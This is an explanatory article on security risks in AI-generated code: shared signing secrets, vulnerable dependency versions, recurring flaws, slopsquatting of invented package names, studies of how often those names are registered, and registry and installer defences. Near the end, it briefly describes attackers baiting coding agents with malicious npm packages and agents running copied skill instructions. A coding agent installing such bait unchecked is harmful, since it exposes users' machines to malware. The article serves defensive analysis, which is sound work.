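Many web applications give a user a digital token after login. The token records who the user is and whether they are an administrator, and the application signs it with a secret key so that nobody can alter it. Anyone who knows the key can forge a token, so it is a serious weakness when a model gives many developers the same key.

Invicti's *Security issues in vibe-coded web applications* (2025) looked for such keys in 20,656 applications that the company's researcher had generated with models including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. One secret, which several models produced, appeared in 1,182 of them (5.7%). Each model also had its own set of secrets that it often repeated, and it reused usernames and passwords.

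Invicti says models copy these secrets from examples in their training data. This is likely, since programming tutorials often contain placeholder keys, but Invicti didn't test it. A person following a tutorial can make the same mistake, though these prompts had asked for applications ready for real use.

The 5.7% is a share of applications the researcher generated for the test, not of live websites. A careful developer would replace the key before putting an application online. Invicti has added the common secrets to the security scanner it sells, so defenders as well as attackers can use the repetition to find the weakness.

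### Old versions with known flaws

A model can name the right package and still choose a version with a security flaw. The attacker doesn't have to publish anything, because the flaw is already in the real package and often has a public description.

In *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 1,000 programming tasks from Stack Overflow and asked them to write a version number beside each package. In 36.7% to 55.7% of the tasks, depending on the model, at least one of the versions had a known flaw. Most of these flaws were public before the models' training data ended.

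The models also tended to choose the same versions. For requests, a Python package for communicating with websites, 75% of the version numbers were 2.31.0, though the package has had more than 50 releases. The typical version was released 9 to 31 months before the model's training cutoff. Wang and colleagues suggest that older versions appear more often in training data because people have had more time to write about them. If many programs use the same flawed version, an attacker may be able to attack them all with one method.

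The headline figures overstate how much the models are to blame because the researchers included only tasks involving packages with at least one recorded flaw. They also substituted the newest release available in February 2026 when a model gave no version, and counted that release's flaws too.

The effect of this substitution is clearest in a second test, where the models listed their packages in a separate file. GPT-5.4 gave a version for only about 176 of the 2,728 packages it mentioned, but the study counted 427 vulnerable versions, so at least 251 must have been substitutes. The substitution probably explains the most common vulnerable version in the main test, Django 6.0.1, which appeared 400 times, since Django 6.0 came out in December 2025, after the training cutoffs of nine of the ten models.

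GPT-5.4 still did worse when it chose the versions itself. In the main test, it gave versions for 95% of packages, and 46.2% of its tasks had a known flaw, compared with 28.1% when it mostly left the versions out. The study didn't check whether an attacker could reach the flaws, and a flaw may do no harm if the program never uses that part of the package.

About 11% of the package references in the main test had no matching release on PyPI, mostly because the model had invented the version number. Unlike an invented package name, an invented version of a real package is no use to an outsider, because only the package's owners can publish new versions. Telling the models to choose safe versions made little difference, but giving them a list of versions to use substantially reduced flaws.

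### Insecure code that recurs

Models can also write the same insecure code for different users. For example, *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) cites research in which models writing C code often left out checks that stop a program from using memory it shouldn't.

In *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software*, Kordonsky, Levi and colleagues (2026) studied how regularly such mistakes recur. They had six models generate 1,050 programs and checked the code with two scanners that look for risky patterns without running it. The table shows the lowest and highest recurrence scores among the six models.

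| Where the same flaws recurred | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| In other programs with the same feature | 31.4% (Grok) | 51.2% (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| When the researchers reworded the task | 12.0% (Grok) | 35.5% (Composer) |
| In the same kind of application | 27.9% (Grok) | 46.4% (Composer) |
| In different kinds of application | 42.3% (GPT-5.2) | 58.7% (Gemini 3 Pro) |

An attacker usually can't read a website's code, but can see that it has a login page or lets users upload files. Kordonsky and colleagues tested whether these visible features, together with a model's past mistakes, could predict hidden flaws in new applications the model wrote. They correctly predicted at least one scanner warning in 69% of applications with one scanner and 73% with the other. The same number of random predictions did so in 10% and 20%, respectively.

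Random prediction is a weak baseline, however, because human developers also make some mistakes more often than others. A comparison with human-written applications would show how much of the predictability comes from the models. The patterns also overlap between models. When the researchers used a different model's past mistakes, they still found about three-quarters as many of the flaws reported by one scanner as they did with the matching model's.

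A scanner warning also doesn't prove that an attack would work. When Kordonsky and colleagues checked a sample by hand, 82% of one scanner's warnings and 74% of the other's pointed to code that was insecure. By contrast, Invicti's researcher reviewed a few dozen of the most serious warnings about the 20,656 generated applications and found that only a handful were real. The researcher also saw fewer classic flaws than expected, such as code that lets a visitor send commands to the database. These results suggest that some security mistakes recur, but that scanner counts are a poor guide to how many an attacker could use.

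### Planted falsehoods

In all these cases, the model makes a mistake that the attacker didn't cause. An attacker can also invent a falsehood and try to get models to repeat it, as in a campaign Netcraft found that targeted developers who use Solana, a blockchain for digital currency.

The attacker built a fake API that looked like a Solana service but sent payments to their own wallet. To promote it, the attacker published tutorials, forum questions and answers, and dozens of GitHub repositories. The GitHub accounts had profile pictures, detailed biographies and credible coding histories. Netcraft found at least five victims who had copied the malicious code into their public projects.

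Netcraft believes that AI coding assistants helped spread the fake API, and some of the victims' projects showed signs that their developers had used such tools. But Netcraft published no example of an assistant recommending the API. The developers could have found it themselves in a tutorial or repository and used an assistant for other parts of the project.

Planting a falsehood takes more work than finding a mistake that a model already makes. The attacker has to produce convincing material and get it into a model's training data or search results, and defenders can find that material and have it removed. But the attacker can choose the victims and the false answer. Even a model that never invented anything could repeat the falsehood, because it would have a source for it.

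## Has anyone been attacked this way?

Attackers have published malware under package names that language models also suggest. But as of early December 2026, nobody has published evidence that an attacker got a package name from a model, or identified anyone who installed malware because a model had invented its name. News reports often treat these claims as one, so the table lists them separately.

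| Claim | Evidence it would take | Public examples |
|---|---|---|
| A researcher ran a harmless test | The researcher's own account | Several, including huggingface-cli and react-codeshift |
| Malware appeared under a name that models also suggest | A malware record, and a model's answer with the same name | At least 24 names |
| An attacker took the name from a model | The attacker's chat logs, or far more matches than guesswork would produce | None |
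| Someone installed malware on a model's advice | The model's answer, the installation and the malware, all from one case | None |

Victims would be hard to find even if there were many. A package manager doesn't record where a user got a package's name, so to confirm an attack, a victim would have to discover the malware, still have the model's answer and connect the two. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore weak evidence that attacks are rare.

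### An empty package with thousands of downloads

Lanyado's 2023 experiment did not show whether strangers would install an invented package. *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, published in March 2024, describes his larger study for the company Lasso Security. He put 47,803 programming questions to four models from OpenAI, Google and Cohere, and found 215 invented names that all four produced. One name that kept coming up was huggingface-cli.

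Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, has a tool called huggingface-cli, but programmers get it by installing a package called huggingface_hub, so the two names are easy to confuse. In December 2023 Lanyado uploaded an empty package to PyPI under the tool's name. He also uploaded a dummy package with a nonsense name that nobody would install on purpose, to estimate how many downloads came from automated scanners.

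After three months, Lanyado reported more than 30,000 "authentic" downloads of the empty package. On the same day, The Register put the number at more than 15,000. Neither account explains the difference, and Lanyado didn't publish the dummy package's download count.

The name had also spread to other people's instructions. By February 2024, the instructions for GraphTranslator, a research project from the Chinese company Alibaba, included installing huggingface-cli, according to The Register's *AI hallucinates software packages and devs download them* (2024). One of Hugging Face's own projects included the fake package until Lanyado reported it.

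Even 15,000 downloads are probably too many for scanners alone, so the experiment is good evidence that people will install a package under an invented name, but weaker evidence that they did so because models suggested it. Some users presumably followed Alibaba's instructions, and others may have known the tool's name and guessed that the package had the same one. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, also noted that the source of the downloads was unclear.

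Lanyado told The Register that he knew of no real attack of this kind, and that one would be hard to identify because it leaves few traces. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms from AI, lists his test as an incident even though it was harmless. OECD's *AI Hallucinations Exploited to Spread Malware* (2025) classes slopsquatting as harm that has already happened, because "malicious packages have been published and installed". That entry is based on a news story by Claburn (2025) and doesn't identify a package or victim.

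### Why downloads are not victims

A registry's download count measures how often computers have fetched a package, and many of them do so automatically. Security companies' scanners fetch new packages this way, and so do mirrors, which are copies of a registry that other organisations maintain. A software team's build system may also reinstall the same packages every time someone changes the program, so one team can account for hundreds of downloads.

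Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, has measured this background traffic on npm. A package published under an invented name that nobody uses typically gets 60 to 100 downloads on its first day and none after that. A new package with 80 downloads may therefore have no users.

Even a download by a real user doesn't prove harm. The malicious code may never run, or it may run on an isolated test machine with nothing worth stealing. To count victims, researchers would need reports from the affected computers or the attacker's own records.

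### unused-imports

The ESLint tool finds mistakes in JavaScript code, and an add-on called eslint-plugin-unused-imports finds imports a program doesn't need. In October 2025, the security company Koi Security reported malware on npm under the shorter name unused-imports. A public malware record, OSV's *Malicious code in unused-imports (npm)* (2025), warns that any computer with the package should be treated as fully compromised.

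The package belonged to a campaign of 126 packages that Koi Security named PhantomRaven. They had collected more than 86,000 downloads since August. The packages looked empty on npm, but each listed a dependency on an outside server, and npm fetched the harmful code from there and ran it during installation.

Koi Security said that the attacker chose names that models invent. It also said it had found other developers' packages that depended on the malware, and that those developers had installed it on the advice of AI assistants. But it published no test in which a model suggested any of the names, and no evidence of how the developers found the packages, so this can't be counted as a confirmed attack with victims. About unused-imports, it says only that an assistant "might suggest" the name.

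People can come up with that name without a model. The real add-on's instructions, which Socket reproduces, tell users they can leave out the "eslint-plugin-" prefix in their settings file and write just "unused-imports". Someone who has seen that file could easily try to install a package of the same name.

Other names in the campaign suggest a different technique, dependency confusion, which relies on high version numbers. Several start with the name of a company, such as Airbnb or GitLab, and look like the names of internal packages. One of the campaign's packages went from version 1.0.3 to 99.0.0, according to Sonatype's *PhantomRaven*.

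#### The author's explanation

In *The Return of PhantomRaven*, written for the security company Endor Labs, Misal and Raj (2026) identified 88 more packages from the same campaign. The packages' author, reportedly a known security researcher, then contacted Misal and Raj and denied any malicious intent. The author claimed to have collected the data to show organisations that they were vulnerable, and to support reports to them or bug bounty claims. Birsan had tested companies in a similar way, but with their permission.

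Misal and Raj saw no sign that the packages had taken passwords or access keys, which contradicts Koi Security and the public malware record. The code gathered email addresses, details of the computer and information about the systems a company uses to build its software. Misal and Raj softened their wording after the exchange but still had good reasons to call the packages malware:

- They collected far more than a researcher would need to prove that an installation had happened.
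- The author could change the code at any time by editing a file on the server.
- Nothing in the packages told users about an experiment.
- The author had used more than 50 throwaway accounts.

The campaign continued after the author's explanation. Mend.io's *PhantomRaven Wave 5* (2026) describes 33 further packages, the latest from 26 April 2026, more than a month later. A comment in the code described it as a security test, which Mend.io interprets as an attempt at an excuse. Mend.io also says the campaign steals credentials, but the code in its report collects email addresses, repository names and details of the computer, not passwords or tokens.

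The unused-imports package is clearly harmful code under a misleading name, but it doesn't firmly belong in the second row of the table because nobody has published a test showing that models suggest it. In *What is Slopsquatting?*, an article for Aikido, Durnas calls it potentially intentional slopsquatting but concedes that the company can't prove what the attackers intended.

The download figures are also inconclusive. The 86,000 downloads average about 680 per package. If Eriksen's figures apply, automated traffic on the first day would explain 60 to 100 of each package's downloads. The rest could be installations by developers, repeated builds or scans of later versions. Durnas found that unused-imports still had 233 downloads a week in early February 2026, and suggests that they came from AI recommendations, old instructions or programs that already depended on the package. npm has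 replaced the package with a harmless placeholder, and may have done so by then, in which case those 233 downloads were harmless.

### react-codeshift

An invented name can spread through copying, even if no model repeats it. Eriksen traced react-codeshift to a single change on 17 October 2025 that added 47 skills to a GitHub repository. A language model had written the skills for AI agents, and at least two of them included instructions to run react-codeshift. The name seems to combine the names of two real tools for updating old code, jscodeshift and react-codemod.

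About 100 other repositories contain the file in its original place. One user copied it into more than 30 repositories, and somebody translated it into Japanese. By 14 January 2026, when Eriksen claimed the name on npm and published an empty package, 237 repositories mentioned the name. Since all the copies come from one mistake, they don't show how often a model would invent the name again.

The empty package had about 74 downloads on the first day and 12 over the next five days, between 1 and 4 a day. Eriksen attributes the first day's downloads to mirrors and scanners, and the other 12 to agents following the copied instructions. Those instructions use a program called npx, which normally asks for permission before installing a new package, but Eriksen expects that agents and most people simply agree.

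Comparing the package's downloads with those of unused names is more informative than looking at the total alone. But the package had no code to report what had installed it, so some of the 12 may have come from people running the command themselves or from late scanners. Eriksen found no popular projects among the copies and no sign of harm. An attacker who had claimed the name first might have reached a dozen computers in five days.

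### The August 2026 reports

In August 2026 several reports appeared to describe real slopsquatting attacks. In the largest case, attackers put hundreds of malicious packages on npm within 48 hours. OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages* tracked 788 of them, and Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* counted 846. The malware was certainly real, and it could take control of Windows, macOS and Linux computers.

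The evidence for slopsquatting is much weaker. OpenSourceMalware used the term in its title but wrote only that the names "appear" to be slopsquatted or randomly generated. The Hacker News (2026) quoted that wording, while Loupia's headline stated as fact that the packages exploited AI hallucinations.

Sonatype doesn't mention models as a source of the names. It says they join a few recurring terms to other words, and thinks the attacker automated parts of the process. A short program with a word list could generate such names. The version numbers often started with 35, which is unusually high for a new package and would also fit dependency confusion. Neither company published a simple test of whether the names come up when several models are asked ordinary programming questions.

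The closest thing to a victim is an engineer at the software company Softjourn. *Nearly one in five packages an AI names do not exist* (Churchill, 2026) reports that an AI coding agent recommended a package that an attacker had registered under an invented name. Softjourn requires its staff to check such recommendations by hand. The engineer saw that the project was a few days old and had almost no downloads, and didn't install it.

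If the account is accurate, a model recommended malware to a real user. But Churchill is retelling another company's story, and the warning signs would also fit a legitimate new project. Other researchers would need the package and the agent's answer to confirm the account.

Amazon has warned that attackers are beginning to probe AI coding systems, according to *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage* (Udinmwen, 2026). The warning is general and doesn't connect any particular package name to a model.

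Attackers can also target coding agents without relying on names the agents invent. ReversingLabs describes malicious npm packages from the North Korean group Famous Chollima that fooled coding agents more often than people. As in the Solana campaign, the attackers created the bait themselves. In the Clerk case, an attacker registered an unclaimed name, but the name came from the company's documentation, and nobody has shown that a model invented it.

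### How often do outsiders register invented names?

Churilov checked the registries for names that models were known to have invented. The five models in the 2026 study had produced 2,282 such names in April. By 7 November, someone had registered 25 of them, or about 1.1%. Most of the 25 were on PyPI, and three were on npm.

| What Churilov found | Names |
|---|---|
| A package with files that Churilov did not inspect | 22 |
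| A package that npm had removed as malware | 1 |
| A placeholder whose publisher said it reserved the name | 1 |
| Another empty package | 1 |

The malware case is the best public example of the sequence that slopsquatting requires. A model invented an unused package name, and somebody later published malware under it. Churilov had never published the name, so the attacker didn't get it from the study. The attacker may still have thought of it independently, and there is no evidence that anyone installed the package because a model suggested it.

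The other registrations are harder to interpret, because researchers and defenders also register invented names, and ordinary developers may choose the same names for their own projects. If PyPI gained 700 to 800 projects a day throughout those six months, it gained about 140,000, so a few matches with a list of plausible names are unsurprising. Like Unit 42, Churilov had no control group, so the 1.1% can't show whether people are more likely to register a name because models invent it.

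The count may also be too low. When PyPI removes a malicious package, its creation date disappears, so Churilov could not tell whether some removed packages had appeared before or after the models' answers.

#### A list published by mistake

Churilov also tested, initially by accident, whether publishing invented names leads people to register them. On 29 April 2026, Churilov privately sent PyPI's security team and the company Socket the list of names that all five models had invented, but uploaded the same list to a public repository by mistake the next day. A copy also went into an open research archive.

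Churilov noticed on 23 July. The list disappeared from the visible files in August but remained in the repository's history and the archive until 7 November. Another user's public copy still contains it. Some of the names had also been deliberately printed in early versions of the paper.

This let Churilov compare published names with similar unpublished ones. The published group was the 104 names that all five models had invented. The main comparison group was the 128 names that exactly four of the models had invented, which Churilov had never published. Churilov matched the groups by name length and how often models had produced the names, and used only the categories that contained names from both groups. That left 87 published and 101 unpublished names.

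Outsiders had registered none of the 87 published names and two of the 101 unpublished ones. If publication made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise about half the time (p = 0.50). Churilov chose the groups and the main test before checking the registries, which makes it less likely that the result comes from choosing a convenient comparison. But the only proof of the timing is Churilov's own private record.

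The study could easily have missed a moderate effect. If outsiders register each name independently with probability *p*, the chance that all 87 published names stay free is

(1 − *p*)^87.

This chance is about 42% if the registration rate is 1%, still 17% if publication doubles the rate to 2%, and about 7% if the rate is 3%. Churilov calculated that publication would have to raise the rate from 1% to about 10.5% for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect.

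The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 6.9 percentage points lower to 2.5 points higher for the published names, so Churilov rules out an increase of more than 2.5 points. But an increase within that limit could still matter to defenders. If the normal rate is 1%, an increase of 2.5 points would more than triple it.

Few people may have seen the list. The archived copy had 20 downloads, and Churilov knows of only one public copy of the repository. The result is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if a well-known website published the names.

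Of the 104 published names, including those without a close match, one had a new owner. It was one of the 13 names printed in the paper, and someone registered it 47 days after it appeared there. Churilov examined the package without running it and found no code. None of the 91 names that were only in the leaked list had a new owner. People may notice names in a paper more than names in a data file, but a single registration isn't enough to show that.

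#### Names that had already hosted malware

Models also suggest some names that attackers used before the study began. Churilov found at least 23 names, 13 on npm and ten on PyPI, under which the registries had already removed malware. The 13 npm names are not counted among the 2,282 invented ones because npm had replaced the malware with a harmless placeholder, so a package existed under each name when the models answered.

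Anyone who followed a model's advice while the malware was still available could have installed it. But the overlap doesn't show that the attackers had consulted a model. They may have chosen a misspelling or shortened name they expected people to type, and a model may later have made the same mistake. A model could also have learned a name from code or discussions that mentioned the malicious package. The name would then have passed from the attacker to the model, which is the reverse of slopsquatting.

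## What can registries and package managers do?

A registry decides who can use a name, so it can stop a slopsquatter before any malware exists. A package manager can only act later, when somebody tries to install the package. Most protections in both are older than slopsquatting and deal with typing errors or hijacked accounts, so some don't work well against invented names.

### Which names a registry refuses

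PyPI refuses names that are taken, barred or part of Python's standard library, as well as names that are easily confused with an existing project's. To find these, it removes the punctuation from the new name, changes every *l* and *i* to 1 and every *o* to 0, and checks whether the result matches an existing project's name converted the same way. This rule can stop impostors, but it also applies to the existing project's owner. In the forum thread *Pypi rename package to similar name without dash*, the owner of a package called nomad-tools describes being unable to publish another called nomadtools, because both names become `n0madt001s`.

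Finally, PyPI compares the name with common misspellings of the 200 packages that other projects depend on most.

Registries can make some of a model's mistakes harmless by ignoring punctuation in package names. PyPI treats `my-package`, `my_package` and `my.package` as the same name (Nesbitt, 2025, *Typosquatting in package managers*), so a model that chooses the wrong separator still leads the user to the right package. On npm the same mistake normally produces an error, and attackers can't exploit it because npm rejects new packages whose names differ from an existing one only in punctuation. For example, nobody can publish `reactnative` because `react-native` exists, according to npm's *New Package Moniker rules*. The Rust registry, crates.io, checks for misspellings with a tool called typomania.

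These rules stop an invented name only if it resembles a real one. In the 2024 study by Spracklen and colleagues, 13.4% of the invented Python names were within two edits of a real package. A two-edit limit would also miss many ordinary typosquats. Nesbitt cites an analysis in which only 18 of 40 past PyPI typosquats were that close to their targets.

Stricter rules would catch more invented names but would also turn away more honest publishers. *TypoSmart* (2025) lists high false positive rates first among the weaknesses of existing detection methods. The best rates are fairly low, however. SpellBound, a system Nesbitt describes, wrongly flagged 0.5% of packages. At that rate, the 700 to 800 projects created on PyPI each day would produce about four false alarms. Administrators could review that many by hand, but automatic refusal would force about four publishers a day to find another name.

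According to npm's *Threats and Mitigations*, npm can detect and block typosquats, but it can't detect dependency confusion. A registry doesn't know the names of companies' internal packages, so it has nothing to compare a new name with. Slopsquatting poses the same difficulty unless somebody tells the registry which names models invent.

### Suspicious names without malware

PyPI usually doesn't remove a harmless package just because its name is suspicious. In the forum thread *Typo squatting on PyPI*, users had reported several packages whose names were misspellings of popular ones. An administrator asked them not to report such packages as malware and said most would stay up unless there were clear signs of abuse. The administrator explained that PyPI's policies are clearer about what a project does now than about what it might do later.

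This is reasonable, since any package could turn malicious, but a patient attacker can exploit it. SLSA (2024), a project that sets standards for software supply chains, warns that an attacker can publish a working copy of a package under a misleading name, such as one invented by a language model, and add malware in a later update. By then, the package would have a history and perhaps some real users.

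### Names that only one owner can use

On npm, a package name can start with a scope, such as `@ember/`. Every user and organisation gets a scope that matches its account name, according to npm's *About scopes*, and only the owner can add packages to it. Scopes are the strongest protection against invented names because they don't depend on spelling or on anyone predicting the mistake.

Scopes don't help if the model leaves the scope out, and a model can also invent a scope. If nobody has an account with that name, an attacker can open one and publish any package under it. An attacker can do the same with repositories if a model invents a GitHub account that doesn't exist.

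PyPI has no scopes. The proposal PEP 752 would add namespaces to Python registries, based on reserved prefixes. In one discussion of it, a programmer who used npm, PyPI and NuGet, Microsoft's registry for .NET, found npm's scopes obvious but had never noticed that NuGet had namespaces. A reserved prefix would still stop outsiders from publishing under it, but users might not realise that a name without the prefix could belong to anyone.

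### What the rules did to the universal names

In April 2026, Churilov asked PyPI's security team and Socket which of the universal names an outsider could register. PyPI answered that 41 could be registered under its name bans and normalisation rules, but didn't say which. Socket judged that 12 of the 18 npm names were registrable. Of the other six, four were in Ember's scope, one belonged to a published package, and npm was holding the last after a security problem.

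These counts are for the earlier, uncorrected list. Churilov has since reduced the PyPI part from 121 names to 88 but has not re-estimated how many are registrable. If PyPI reviewed all 121, then between 8 and 41 of the remaining 88 were registrable at the time, depending on how many of the 33 deleted names were among the 41 registrable ones. The npm count is more certain because the correction removed only two names, both of which Socket had already ruled out, so 12 of the remaining 16 were registrable.

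Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, adds the two counts together and gives a total of 53 registrable names, which Churilov's corrected paper no longer supports.

The rules therefore blocked many of the names but left enough for an attacker to use. It was also hard to report the list to npm. Its security mailbox no longer accepted outside reports, and its support site sent Churilov to a bug-bounty programme that didn't suit the findings. So Socket reviewed the npm names, although only npm can block them.

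### Quarantine and placeholders

Once somebody reports malware, a registry can limit the damage. The main option for PyPI's administrators used to be deleting the whole project, which is almost impossible to undo. Since August 2024 they have also been able to quarantine a project, which hides it from package managers and stops its owner from changing it. An administrator can restore the project if the report was wrong.

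By the end of 2024, the administrators had quarantined about 140 projects and cleared only one, according to PyPI's *Project Quarantine* (2024). False alarms therefore seem rare, at least among the cases administrators judge serious enough to quarantine.

PyPI has since automated part of the process, so reports from trusted researchers can trigger a quarantine without an administrator. PyPI describes how this worked in 2026, when attackers added malware to the popular package telnyx. The quarantine came 3 hours and 42 minutes after the upload, and nearly half of that time passed before anyone reported the malware.

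PyPI received more than 2,000 malware reports in 2025 and dealt with 66% of them within four hours and 92% within a day (PyPI, 2025). These times don't include how long the malware was available before anyone noticed it. They are still impressive for a small team. According to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook, PyPI has one full-time safety engineer, who works with a few volunteer administrators and outside reporters.

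After removing malware, a registry has to decide what to do with the package's name. PyPI often blocks reuse of the name, so the next person who tries to install the package gets an error. npm replaces the malware with a harmless placeholder. Both methods keep other attackers from taking the name, but a placeholder also makes the name look real to anyone who only checks whether the package exists. The placeholder installs successfully, and the user discovers the mistake when the program fails.

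This matters for the 23 or more names in Churilov's study that had already hosted malware. Churilov calls such names natural targets for slopsquatting because models still suggest them. But placeholders already protect the 13 on npm, and PyPI may have barred some or all of the other ten. Outsiders can't easily find out, since PyPI doesn't publish its list of barred names. In the forum thread *Checking if a package name is allowed or forbidden/reserved on PyPI*, a developer reports having written a tool to make the list searchable, but the work had stalled.

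### Registering the names first

Defenders can also claim an invented name before an attacker does. For example, programmers who want the Ruby tool bundler sometimes type "bundle" instead. In 2011 Will Leinweber registered that name on RubyGems, the Ruby package registry, for a package that only installs bundler. It has had 8 million downloads, according to Nesbitt, though some of these were probably automatic.

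This worked because everyone who typed the wrong name wanted the same package. With an invented name, it may be unclear which real package the user needs, or whether one exists. A defender can then only publish an empty package or ask the registry to block the name.

#### How many names

Spracklen and colleagues collected 205,474 invented names, far too many for anyone to register and maintain, but the 104 universal names made up 42% of the invented mentions in Churilov's tests. Reserving the most common names would therefore remove a large part of the risk with little work. Each further name reserved would reduce the risk very little.

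The 42% is an upper limit on what reserving those names could achieve, because it includes names that attackers can't register anyway. The list would also need regular updates as new models appear, and different questions might produce different names.

#### Who pays and who decides

Registering a name is free, but the defender has to keep the account secure for as long as models repeat that name. An attacker who took over the account could use every name reserved under it to spread malware. The defender would have to still be around in ten years, which favours the registry over an individual researcher.

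Registries also have good reasons to object when outsiders reserve names in bulk. In June and July 2025, somebody used many new accounts to create 1,525 empty projects on PyPI. Many of the names may have been commands from popular projects, since a command, like huggingface-cli, can differ from the name of its package. The projects contained no malware, but PyPI still had to investigate, and it blocked new accounts from the email provider involved, as PyPI's *Prohibiting inbox.ru email domain registrations* (2025) explains. A defender reserving names in bulk to protect users could look much the same to a registry.

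Empty packages may also break the rules. A 2017 draft of PyPI's policy on names counted a project with no content as name squatting. An older npm policy required every package to do something, even if it was silly.

A registry can avoid these problems by barring a name directly, which requires no account or empty package. It can reverse the decision if someone has a good use for the name. In the 2017 discussion, one participant suggested that PyPI's maintainers should be able to bar names in advance for security reasons. ClawHub, the catalogue of agent skills, has also considered reserving risky names.

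#### What it costs honest publishers

Models tend to invent short, descriptive names, which developers also want for their own projects, so each name a registry reserves leaves developers with one fewer to choose from. A developer who tries to register a reserved name may not learn why PyPI refused it, and has to ask the registry's staff for help.

That can take a long time. PyPI handled more than 500 requests about the ownership of names in 2025. It previously had a nine-month backlog but now looks at new requests within a week on average. On npm, a publisher can open a support ticket, but npm's *Dispute Resolution* does not guarantee that the name will be transferred.

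Barring a hundred or so names would hardly affect anyone, but barring every name in the 2024 study would affect more people, since it would block about a quarter as many names as PyPI has projects.

### Logs of failed lookups

Registries could find the most dangerous names without querying any models, because their servers can record every failed lookup. If thousands of people try to install the same nonexistent package, the registry can block that name before less requested ones. Unlike a list that researchers compile from model output, the log would show which names people try to install.

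An attacker with the same log would know which names to register first. Nesbitt has heard people call these logs "toxic waste" for this reason. The logs could also expose companies' internal package names, which enter the log whenever a misconfigured computer looks for them in the public registry.

A registry can't tell from a failed lookup whether a model invented the name, a user mistyped it or the owner deleted the package. This hardly matters when deciding which names to bar, because any such name is dangerous if enough people try to install it. But the registry would need to ignore automated traffic, or an attacker could flood it with false requests to get useful names barred. The safest approach is probably for the registry to use the log of failed lookups internally and publish only totals.

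### Why it isn't enough to check that a package exists

People often advise programmers to check that a suggested package exists before installing it. In Schipper's example of how this can go wrong, a programmer asks a model for a Python package that extracts tables from PDF files, and the model recommends tabula.

The programmer looks up tabula on PyPI and finds a package that formats plain-text tables and has nothing to do with PDF files. Its last release was in November 2012. The programmer needed tabula-py, which has a different owner.

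No attacker was involved, and the lookup result was accurate, but the lookup checked the wrong thing. The programmer will probably notice the mistake when the code fails. But a stranger's code is now on the computer, and the programmer's security depends on how well that stranger protects an account that may have been idle for 14 years.

Even when nobody owns an invented name at first, the check works only until an attacker registers it.

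Schipper took the tabula example from a paper by Akash Raj and Sargam Sahu, who built a tool to detect invented packages. Half of the bad recommendations the tool flagged were for packages that existed on PyPI, so a simple lookup would have accepted them. On 2 September 2026, Schipper looked up four of the paper's examples and found all four.

Lookups can also reject correct code, such as a program that loads Ember's modules. Schipper checked 34 package names that AI agents had tried to install on one computer in August 2026. Only one was missing from the registries, and it was Schipper's own unpublished tool. The sample is tiny, but it shows why developers might start to ignore lookup warnings.

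A useful check must confirm that the package does what the user needs and comes from the expected publisher. The project's official website is usually a better place to start than the registry, although some companies' own instructions also contain wrong names. Tools that look up names while a model writes code face the same problem.

### Controls at installation

Package managers and companies can add further checks when someone installs a package. The table shows what each can do against an invented name or a related attack.

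| Control | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Lockfile | Unexpected changes to packages a project already uses | A malicious package that someone adds to the project |
| Approved list | Every package that nobody has approved | A malicious package that someone approves by mistake |
| Private mirror | Packages the company has chosen not to copy | Malware, if the mirror copies everything |
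| Minimum package age | Malware that somebody detects during the wait | Malware that goes unnoticed for longer |
| Blocked install scripts | Code that runs during installation | Code that runs when a program loads the package |
| Sandboxed installation | Theft from the rest of the computer during installation | Harm after the package leaves the sandbox |
| Human review | Packages that look wrong to the reviewer | A convincing fake |

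#### Lockfiles, approved lists and mirrors

A lockfile records the exact version of every package in a project, along with a checksum, a short code that changes if the file changes. Lockfiles would have protected many users of litellm. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of installations were fetching the newest version automatically when the attackers added their malware.

Lockfiles do little against slopsquatting. When a developer first adds an invented package, the package manager records the attacker's version and checksum in the lockfile, so everyone else on the team installs the same malware.

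An approved list is much more effective, because an invented name won't be on it, whether or not an attacker has registered the name. A company can enforce the list by blocking access to the public registry and running a private mirror, which holds copies of only the packages it allows. But somebody has to review every new package and everything it depends on. A mirror that fetches any package on request doesn't offer this protection. Nesbitt also warns that a badly configured mirror that combines several registries can be open to dependency confusion.

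#### Minimum package age

Many package managers can now refuse to install anything published in the last few days, a rule known as a cooldown. By September 2026, npm, Yarn, Bundler and several others had added this option (Nesbitt, 2026, *Package Manager Trends*). pip and uv offer it for Python, and Rust's package manager, Cargo, will get it in Rust 1.100 (Gooding, 2026, *Rust 1.100 Will Add Dependency Cooldowns to Cargo*).

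Most users have to turn on the waiting period themselves. pnpm, an alternative to npm's command-line tool, has imposed a 24-hour wait by default since April 2026, but npm's own option is off by default. The blogger Robert argues that for most projects, leaving it off by default amounts to having no such protection.

A cooldown works well when attackers hijack a popular package, because so many people use it that someone soon notices. PyPI quarantined both litellm and telnyx within four hours, so even a one-day wait would have been enough. But in slopsquatting, an attacker loses nothing by registering an invented name and waiting a week, because the model will keep recommending it. The cooldown helps only if a scanner or researcher finds the malware during the wait, and a package with almost no users attracts less attention.

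A waiting period makes it harder for an attacker to publish a harmless package and add malware later. The new version has to wait as well, which gives scanners time to examine it.

Delaying new releases has modest drawbacks. *Nothing Installs at Our Company Until It's a Week Old* (Jurković, 2026) describes a company that made its staff wait seven days for new npm and PyPI releases. In the first 12 days, the system refused 71 downloads, and all those that Jurković checked were normal releases. Twelve days is too short to judge the benefit, since a serious attack may come only a few times a year.

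Cooldowns also delay security fixes. Dependabot and Renovate, two tools that update packages automatically, make an exception when the new version repairs a known flaw. An old program may also ignore a cooldown setting without warning, as an outdated version of pnpm did in a case Nesbitt mentions. npm 12 and pnpm 12 now report an error for any setting they don't recognise.

#### Install scripts and sandboxes

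GitHub announced that npm 12 blocks install scripts by default and no longer fetches dependencies from outside web addresses unless the user allows it. The PhantomRaven packages relied on both install scripts and outside dependencies, so either default would have blocked their method.

Some other languages never had the problem of install scripts. Robert notes that Go doesn't run a package's code during installation, and that PHP's package manager, Composer, doesn't run scripts from dependencies. Ruby still allows some packages to run code during installation. pip users can prevent this by accepting only wheels.

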